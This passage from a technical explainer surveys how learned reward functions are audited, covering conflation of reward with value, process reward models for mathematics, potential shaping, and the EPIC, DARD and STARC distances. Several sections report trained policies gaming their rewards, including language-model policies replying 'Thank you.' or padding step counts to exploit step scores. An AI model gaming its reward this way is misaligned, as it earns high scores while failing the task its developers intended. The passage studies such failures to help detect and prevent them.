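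| Model size and training | Within-prompt pairwise accuracy | Average rating of selected responses, relative to correct averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct averages | 75.3% | – |
| 1.7 billion parameters, no averages | 76.1% | −0.118 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, correct averages | 73.4% | – |
| 0.6 billion parameters, no averages | 74.2% | −0.095 |

At both sizes, the version trained without averages was the most accurate within prompts but selected worse data than the version trained with correct averages. The difference in accuracy is under one percentage point, which is too small to show that the two skills conflict. But a developer who chose a reward model for filtering by its pairwise accuracy would have chosen the wrong one. Training with shuffled averages was about as harmful as training without any, so the benefit came from learning which prompts had better answers,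 not just from having an extra training target.

Prompt-level scores are less reliable as an absolute standard. For five of the six reward models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. A developer should therefore fix the share of responses to keep instead of reusing a cut-off from another dataset.

How useful prompt-level information is depends on the goal of the selection. HelpSteer's human ratings differ between prompts as well as within them, so favoring prompts with good answers will raise the average rating. It will also change the mix of prompts, probably towards easier ones, which may not suit a developer who wants a policy to improve on hard prompts. In a preliminary experiment, *Poolwise* trained language models on data filtered with and without the prompt averages and detected no difference between the models.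 A developer who must cover every prompt may do better to keep the best response to each one, and then the within-prompt figure is again the right one to report.

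## How can a reward function be right over an episode and wrong at each step?

A policy playing a game or doing a long task makes many choices in each episode and can receive a reward after every one. An auditor can compare the learned and reference rewards at each step, or sum each over a stretch of the episode and compare the totals. The totals usually agree better over longer stretches, even if the learned reward is mostly wrong at individual steps.

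A simple model shows why. Let the reference reward at step $t$ be $H_t = c + e_t$ and the learned reward be $M_t = c + f_t$. The shared part $c$ is constant within an episode and has a variance of 0.1 across episodes. It might reflect how hard the level is. The terms $e_t$ and $f_t$ are independent noise with a variance of 1 at each step. Over $T$ steps, the shared part adds up to $Tc$, with a variance of $0.1T^2$, while the variance of the summed noise is only $T$. The correlation between the two sums is therefore

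$$\frac{0.1T^2}{0.1T^2+T} = \frac{0.1T}{0.1T+1}.$$

This is 0.09 for a single step, 0.71 for 25 steps and 0.99 for 1,000. (Psychologists use an equivalent formula, named after Spearman and Brown, to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions.) But summing doesn't make the reward for any one step more accurate. In this model, learned and reference reward are unrelated within an episode.

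The noise in the per-step rewards cancels because the policy that produced the data encountered overrated and underrated situations about equally often. Over 1,000 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each step typically adds up to about 32 points. But a policy that learns to stay in one situation that the learned reward overrates by 2 points per step would receive 2,000 points too many.

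### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues compared sums over 25 and 1,000 steps in all nine of their Atari games, including Q\*bert. In most of their experiments, a program that preferred the clip with the higher score replaced the human annotator. The reward models trained on its labels generally matched the score well, especially over 1,000 steps. With human labels, the longer window improved the match in Hero, as it did in Q\*bert, but not in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge, where the annotator consistently wanted something other than points. Summing only removes errors that are about as likely to be positive as negative.

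Errors over short windows aren't always harmful. In the racing game Enduro, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The reward model failed to distinguish many such clips, and its training loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. But it learned to recognize important events such as crashes, and the trained policies played better than humans.

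In other games, a policy could exploit the imprecise timing of the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from a successful run and using it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its game score collapsed during training while the learned reward rose sharply.

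This is compatible with the good agreement in the plots, which show how a policy behaved after training alongside the reward model. A new policy learns by a different route and can reach situations the labels never covered.

In the normal procedure, the policy plays 100,000 steps, the annotator compares random 25-step clips from that play, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far. This cycle repeats 500 times. If the policy starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the exploit soon shows up throughout the clips, and the annotator can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in score, particularly when the labels contained errors, but they found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. This correction depends on the annotator recognizing useless behaviour in a clip shorter than two seconds.

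### Paying for the approach

Suppose a key lies four steps from where the policy starts. The reference reward is 1 for taking the key and 0 for everything else. The learned reward gives 0.25 for each step towards the key. If the policy walks straight to the key, its return is 1 under both rewards, and if it stands still, its return is 0 under both. Across episodes of these two kinds, the returns have a correlation of 1.

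The two rewards agree less closely at individual steps. Within a 25-step clip that contains the whole walk, their correlation is 0.47. Comparing that clip with one in which the policy stands still won't expose their disagreement, because both rewards predict the same preference.

If the policy steps towards the key and back again for 100 steps, it earns 0.25 points of learned reward for each of the 50 steps towards the key. That totals 12.5 points, though it never takes the key. Deducting 0.25 for each step away would cancel this gain, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

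Engineers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal. The cyclist learned to circle the goal without arriving. In a boat-racing game, a policy that earned points for hitting targets along the course kept circling through the same targets and never finished the lap.

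### Mistaking value for reward

Human preferences can introduce this error too. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. Suppose a person compares two clips, one where the robot moves closer to the treasure and one where it moves away, and it doesn't reach the treasure in either. The standard training formula assumes that people compare the rewards earned within each clip. The robot earns nothing in either clip, so the formula predicts no preference, but most people would prefer the one where it gets closer.

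Such a choice reflects the value of a state, meaning the reward that a good policy can expect from there onwards. If a reward model treats the choice as evidence about immediate reward, it will pay the policy for being in a promising place. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. They define it as a learned reward that is equivalent, up to scale and a constant, to

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

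where $r$ is the reference reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation.

The paper's main example has three states, here called start, halfway and goal. The rewards are 0 at the start, −1 halfway and a large amount $M$ at the goal. Each attempt to leave the start succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From halfway, the policy can wait or move to the goal, and after the goal it always returns to the start. Performance is the average reward per step over an endless run.

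With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and yields 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward differs from the reference only by giving 0.2 at the halfway point, a policy receives 20.4 for waiting there for 102 steps and 20.2 for making the round trip. A policy that maximizes the learned reward will therefore wait there forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible result.

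For the same numbers, the table gives the value of each state (measured from the start) and the learned reward at $\beta = 0.07$:

| State | Reference reward | Value | 93% reward, 7% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 |

The learned reward is almost perfect at the start and the goal. On a normal round trip, it adds up to 20.4 instead of 19, so an auditor who compared totals for a policy that behaves as intended would find little wrong. But any $\beta$ above about 0.061 makes waiting halfway the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the optimized policy earns −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

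They also prove that ordinary training can produce a reward model that completely conflates reward with value. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and prefer the one that leads to the more valuable state. With unlimited data, a reward model trained as if these choices reflected immediate reward can fit them only if its scores equal the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the resulting policy waits halfway forever if the goal is worth more than about 1.01 points. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause this failure.

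A task is vulnerable when the policy can't often visit the most rewarding states but can often visit states that are valuable and earn little reward themselves. Marklund and colleagues see both conditions in the Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy has to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding.

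It's less clear that human foresight caused these failures, since the program that labelled most of the Atari clips used only the score within each clip. However, reward for the key could have spread to the climb just before it, because both appear in the same clip. Some runs also included automatic labels that ranked any expert clip above any clip of the early policy, which would favour expert-like approaches whether or not they scored. The theory fits the human-labelled runs better, because Ibarz and colleagues noticed that the annotator preferred clips in which the policy seemed to explore in particular directions. The resulting "reward pits" trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour.

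The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that learned rewards in practice are exact mixtures of this kind. The example is more relevant to long tasks with rewards along the way than to a chatbot that writes one response and receives one score, because the chatbot has no halfway state to wait in.

One remedy keeps the comparisons but changes the assumption about how people make them. Van Roy suggests scoring a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of its final state, and learning the reward and value functions together. Comparisons of single moves from the same state wouldn't be enough to separate the two functions, because the immediate reward for the shared state cancels out.

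### Judging clips by the quality of the decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also take the starting point into account. They assume that people prefer the clip whose decisions were closer to optimal. If the outcomes of actions are predictable, the shortfall is

$$V_*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V_*(\text{end})\Big].$$

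The regret of a segment measures the mistakes in one clip, unlike the regret that comes from optimizing the wrong reward. It equals the best total reward possible from the start of the clip, minus the sum of the rewards in the clip and the best total possible from its end. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and it starts five steps away. Two steps towards the goal give a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while two steps away give −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards within the clips add up to −2 in both cases.

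Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 of their preferences between short clips. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. The regret model predicted their choices clearly better than the sum of rewards did, though neither did very well. The regret model had a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for coin tosses (lower is better).

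With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the sum-based model did, but with several hundred, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the sum-based model, which did worse than random behaviour without them. Their method assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is easier in a small game with known rules than in most real tasks.

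They also identify a gap in clip comparisons that exists even if people do judge by summed reward. If we add 2 points to the reward for every step in the robot example, two clips of equal length still differ by the same amount, so the labels can't rule out the new reward. But each step now earns a point instead of losing one, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Adding a constant to the reward for every response to a prompt is harmless because the policy can't change the prompt, but a policy can often change how many steps it takes, so adding a constant to every step can make it behave very badly.

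Whether foresight in people's choices causes harm depends on what the reward model learns from it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, being halfway in the three-state example has a value of 18.6, but waiting there has a shortfall of 1.19 per step. The negative of this shortfall is called the advantage, and a learned reward equal to it would give the policy no reason to wait. In theory, such a reward has the same optimal policies as the reference. However, Marklund and colleagues report that a later study by Knox and others found that policies did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

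### Scoring the steps of a solution

Language models often solve mathematics problems in several written steps. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, while a process reward model scores each step. To choose among finished solutions, a developer combines each solution's step scores into one, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Both kinds of model can then pick the best solution, but locating a mistake requires accurate step scores.

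Checking every step by hand is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo labels. They have a language model complete the solution several times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this frequency estimates the step's value rather than its correctness. A strong model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step. The labels therefore conflate reward with value, even though they don't come from anyone's preferences.

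They trained process reward models on different labels and tested each one in two ways. In best-of-8 selection, the model chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score was how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over seven sets of problems. On the benchmark ProcessBench, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The F1 score for this task combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

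| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The top three rows are in opposite orders on the two tests. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data came last on both, so this isn't a general rule. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). But the differences on ProcessBench are large, and a developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would have missed them.

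One reason is that language models often reach the right answer through wrong steps, especially on hard problems. Best-of-n selection counts these solutions as successes, so a reward model can miss the mistakes without scoring lower, and may even score lower for catching them. On ProcessBench examples with a right answer and a flawed step, a model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the mistake 3.8% of the time on average, while one trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time.

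Some process reward models seem to have become outcome reward models. Zhang and colleagues examined publicly released models and found that four of them gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so its score often determined the total. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, using only the last step's score worked better than multiplying the scores or taking the lowest, which is expected if each score predicts eventual success.

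Better labels improved both results. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data in their initial test. Their largest process reward model, trained on data filtered this way, reached a best-of-8 accuracy of 69.3% and scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. An outcome reward model of the same size had almost the same best-of-8 accuracy, 68.9%, but scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench.

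### Training on step scores

Errors in individual step scores do more harm when the scores are used for reinforcement learning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human step labels. When the model chose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when they used it to train a policy in the usual way, by summing the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

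The usual method credits each step with its own score and the scores of all later steps. In one nine-step solution that contained mistakes, the first three steps, which only planned the work, received credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The six steps that attempted the calculation all received negative credit. Training on such examples taught the policy to plan without ever solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues therefore based the credit on the lowest score in the solution, roughly the rule they used for selection. All nine steps in the example then received negative credit. Training remained stable for more than 200 updates, and the average benchmark score rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained only by checking final answers. The policy trained with step scores also reached the same accuracy as the other policy on one benchmark in about 30% as many updates, so step scores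 can speed up learning.

The policy still began to exploit the reward model at around update 270, producing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so the score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that improvement came from a single benchmark, but two other base models also did best with the combination of step scores and answer checks.

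*PRPO* (2026) explains the collapse differently. It hypothesizes that step scores fluctuate within a solution and give the policy conflicting signals. It also objects that using only the lowest score discards the information in the higher ones. Both problems could occur together.

A policy can also exploit the number of steps, as the argument about adding a constant suggests. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The policy wrote more and more steps as its reward rose, presumably because easy, correct steps improve the average. Another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the policy ended up writing single-step solutions. Cheng and colleagues also saw single-step solutions after using a baseline that penalized longer solutions more heavily.

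Scores that are reasonable for each step can also add up to a bad episode. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, which can take more than 60 turns. During training, one language model scored each turn. The outcome score for the finished edit came from automatic checks, a different language model or both, depending on the task. The results below are for 81 new tasks. "Fine Cut" is the longest type of task, in which the policy adds sound and transitions.

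| Training | Outcome score, all tasks | Outcome score, Fine Cut | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome score only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Turn scores added, constant weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Turn scores added, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With a constant weight on the turn scores, the policy learned to inspect more footage and reason for longer. Both are sensible for an editor, but the policy did so much of them that it often ran out of budget before delivering an edit. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome score fell.

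Reducing the weight on the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept much of the early benefit, especially on Fine Cut. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model label the untrained policy's turns on that task, it rated 17% good and 36% bad. Training on the outcome alone gives every turn in a run the same credit, which makes it hard to learn which ones helped. The reward for the whole episode was too coarse here, although the Fine Cut result comes from only 26 tasks and relies on a language model's judgement of the edits. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the outcome score fall in the constant-weight run, so a developer copying the method would need a trustworthy outcome score as well as the turn scores.

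## Which step-by-step differences are harmless?

A learned reward of 0.25 for each step towards a key let a policy collect points by walking back and forth. Deducting 0.25 for each step away would cancel the gain and make the reward harmless. On a straight walk to the key, both versions give the same reward at every step, so they disagree with the reference reward equally, even though only the first can be exploited. The amount of disagreement at individual steps therefore doesn't show whether the incentive is wrong.

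### Potential shaping

Engineers often add rewards for progress so that a policy learns faster, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It uses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives a number to each state, such as a measure of closeness to the goal. When the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the reference reward plus

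$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum.

Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the policy gains the discounted potential of each intermediate state on arrival and loses the same amount on leaving. This leaves the starting potential, $\Phi(s_0)$, which is subtracted, and the discounted potential of the final state, which is added. The policy can't influence the first term because it doesn't affect the starting state. The second term is zero if the final state has zero potential, and it approaches zero if the episode never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1. All policies with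 the same start then gain or lose the same amount, so their order stays the same.

In the key example, let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential rise by 0.25 with each step closer to the key, from 0 at the start to 0.75 beside the key. After the policy takes the key, the potential is 0. Taking the key therefore earns the reference reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of 0 − 0.75, for a total of 0.25. The corrected reward, which includes a deduction for steps away from the key, thus equals the reference reward plus potential shaping.

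Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* why the potential at the end of an episode matters. A policy chooses between two final states. One has a reference reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reference reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the policy starts from a potential of 0 and $\gamma = 1$, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the policy chooses the wrong state. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, and the same rule applies when a time limit ends the episode. If time ran out while the policy stood beside the key, the policy would keep 0.75 points that the reference doesn't give, unless the developer deducted them on the last step.

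Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged without further assumptions about the environment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, although with a KL penalty it changes the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The harmless prompt offsets in language-model training are potential shaping in a one-step episode.

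### The long-run value of an action

The best action in a state is the one with the highest long-run value, which includes the immediate reward and everything that follows. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. Write $V(s)$ for the expected return when that policy also chooses the first action. The advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

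is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average.

Potential shaping lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, as Klassen (2016) derives in slides on the theorem. Shaping therefore leaves the advantage unchanged, whichever policy the auditor uses to calculate it. The table shows this at three steps from the key, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best policy followed after the first move.

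| Move | Reference reward | Shaped reward | Long-run value, reference | Long-run value, shaped | Advantage under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the key | 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | −0.03 | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Away from the key | 0 | −0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −0.15 |

The immediate rewards differ for every move, and the advantages are identical.

The uncorrected reward has the opposite problem. When the policy is one step from the key, taking the key earns 0.25 and ends the episode. Stepping away earns nothing immediately but lets the policy walk back and forth forever, which is worth 1.18 at the same discount. The immediate rewards therefore rank the two moves correctly, but the long-run values do not.

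The advantage, not the reward for a single step, is therefore the right measure of a local incentive. When a language model writes one response per episode, the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt is already the difference in their advantages.

This also explains two results about human foresight. If the potential is the value under the best policy, $V_*$, the shaped reward for each action equals, on average, that action's advantage. So a reward model that has learned the advantage exactly, as the regret model of Knox and colleagues allows, has learned the reference reward plus harmless shaping. The conflated reward of Marklund and colleagues also includes the value of a state but does not subtract the value of the previous one, so an agent is rewarded for waiting.

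Whether a difference is harmless also depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats uncertainty about a learned reward as acceptable if all the candidate rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. Rewards that differ only by shaping meet this condition when used to train a policy to maximize its return, but not when used by a search program that picks whichever next step has the highest immediate score. In the table, the reference reward would give such a program no guidance, while the shaped reward would lead it to the key.

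### EPIC: removing the shaping before comparing

Correlating the returns of two reward functions can give a misleading measure of how different they are when episodes start in different places, because shaping then adds a different amount to each episode's return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested this on a simulated mass that moves along a line. They compared a reward for reaching the centre with a shaped version of it. The distance they measured between the returns corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37, even though both rewards have the same best policy.

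Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward to a standard form. This step is called canonicalization:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is a random action, and $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, every move out of $s$ earns less by the same amount. Subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ undoes this. Adding $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving $s'$ undoes the effect of the potential of $s'$, the state where the move ends, and the last term removes constant shifts.

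EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalized rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, meaning moves from one state to another. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from following the best policy for the learned reward is at most

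$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the reference reward. $K$ is a coverage factor, like the one in the regret bound of Dandapanthula and colleagues. It has to be large if either reward's best policy makes some transition much more often than the chosen collection does.

EPIC's main weakness comes from drawing $S$ and $S'$ independently. Many of these transitions are impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because a move that is impossible in training might be possible somewhere else. A hand-written reward formula at least gives teleporting a well-defined reward. A neural network that was never trained on teleportation may give it almost any score, and those scores affect the canonicalized reward of ordinary moves.

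### DARD: keeping to possible moves

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. It uses a model of the environment to predict where each action leads. The canonicalization becomes

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

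where the model generates $S'$ as a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ as one that could follow $s'$. DARD then uses the same correlation-based distance as EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They trained one reward model on numerical reward labels and another on preferences. A policy trained on the first model had an average return of 82, about as good as training on the true reward, while a policy trained on the second averaged 33. Using transitions from a policy that acted at random, EPIC placed the worse model closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse model and 0.050 for the better one.

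The small difference in DARD distance gives little indication of such a large difference in return. In the other environment, where the policy had to dodge bouncing balls, a policy trained on a reward model with a larger distance (0.110) did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. DARD distance can therefore rank reward models in one environment without showing how much reward a policy will lose.

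DARD has no proven bound on regret. It also works badly when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model dominates the comparison. This often happens for robots with very short time steps. DARD can also still include impossible moves, because the last term of its formula pairs a state that could follow $s$ with a state that could follow $s'$, and there may be no single move between the two.

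### STARC: comparing advantages

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other.

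STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore all three kinds of difference. One way to canonicalize a reward is to choose any fixed policy, calculate its value function $V$ under that reward, and take

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\big] - V(s).$$

The expectation is $Q(s,a)$ by definition, so the canonicalized reward is the advantage. STARC then divides each of the two canonicalized rewards by a measure of its overall size and computes the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves this distance so that it runs from 0, when the two rewards rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order.

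The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. Let $J$ be a policy's expected return under the reference reward, and suppose the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\Big)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. This covers any change of policy that the learned reward favours, not just a move to the optimum. It also measures the loss against the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward, which can be large even when the choice of policy hardly matters. Skalse and colleagues proved a matching lower bound as well: if the distance is large, some change of policy that the learned reward approves really does lose a lot.

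One experiment compared the STARC, EPIC and DARD distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. These rewards were not learned, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network gives unreliable scores to unfamiliar moves.

In larger environments, an auditor has to estimate the distance from samples, and the errors can be large. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for the robot arm with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but they estimated 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. For two exactly opposite rewards, they estimated 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still ranked the pairs sensibly, but they were too inaccurate to support a regret bound.

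### Rare errors in an averaged distance

EPIC and DARD both average over a chosen collection of transitions, so they can hide a rare error just as a pooled correlation can. Gleave and colleagues built the "Mirage" reward to demonstrate this in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two reward models that learned from the true reward. The distances depend on whose moves EPIC averaged over.

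| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy | EPIC distance, expert policy | EPIC distance, mixture of both | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. Mirage produced by far the worst policy, although it appears to be the best of the three rewards when judged on the moves of the random policy or the expert alone. The random policy seldom came near the false goal, and the expert almost never did. The problem showed up in the mixture of the two because the expert often moved the point past the wall and the random moves then took it off the usual route.

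The regret bound still holds for Mirage, but only with a very large $K$, and an auditor who didn't know about the false goal would have no reason to choose a value that large.

An exactly computed STARC distance covers every policy, but a sampled estimate can miss the same transitions. Even in an exact calculation, one bad transition among a million may barely affect the distance, and the constant $U$ then has to be large enough to compensate.

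Taking a maximum instead of an average avoids the problem in theory. If two rewards never differ by more than $\delta$ on any transition, a policy's discounted return can differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ between them. Switching to a policy that the learned reward prefers can therefore lose at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

a limit that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses in deriving bounds for STARC. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the loss below one point would require the rewards to agree to within 0.005 everywhere. No sample of ordinary behaviour can establish that, and shaping would have to be removed first, since it can make $\delta$ large without doing any harm.

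### A reward for not seeing the goal

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined a reward model that seemed to work. In a small grid world, a policy earned 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block, which appeared at random in one of two corners. The reward model learned from images of an expert's moves, labelled with the true reward. Its scores closely matched the true reward on moves in that environment.

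Michaud and colleagues measured how much each pixel affected the reward model's score. The true reward depends on where the goal was before the move, but the model hardly used the earlier image. They guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 1 point if no goal block is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. The two rules give the same reward during normal play because the goal disappears from view when the policy covers it.

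They confirmed the guess with hand-edited images. When they deleted the goal, the score was close to 1, although the policy had reached nothing. When they added a second goal in the other corner, reaching one of the two scored about 0. An image with many goals got a large negative score.

They then trained policies in a second environment that always had goals in both corners. The learned scores were wrong on nearly every move, at about 0 instead of 1 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for everything else. The resulting policies still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because covering one of the two goals left fewer goals visible and so raised the score.

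They also described, but did not run, a third environment in which an object removes all the goals when the policy touches it. The learned reward function would reward the policy for touching the object, and the policy would earn nothing under the true reward.

How much a reward model's output changed was a poor predictor of harm in Atari as well. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model's output depended mainly on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues hid the display, the learned rewards became very noisy. A policy trained on these noisy rewards earned 540 points, 58% of what training on the true reward achieved without the display. The corresponding figure with the display visible was 41%.

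Potential shaping is harmless in every environment, as long as the potential is zero where an episode ends. Most other harmless differences are harmless only in some environments. Redistributing reward between two equally likely outcomes makes no difference until one of them becomes more likely. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards that lead to the same route across a grid when every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, one of the rewards makes a detour worthwhile because the direct route passes a cliff.

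They also describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned the order A, C, B. A policy that can reach A will behave perfectly, but if A becomes unavailable it will choose C, the worst of the three. Such an error can matter even if the environment stays the same, because a policy that has trained for longer may find a way to the goal-removing object, or to Mirage's false goal, that an earlier version never found.

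## Can a reward model order test pairs correctly for the wrong reasons?

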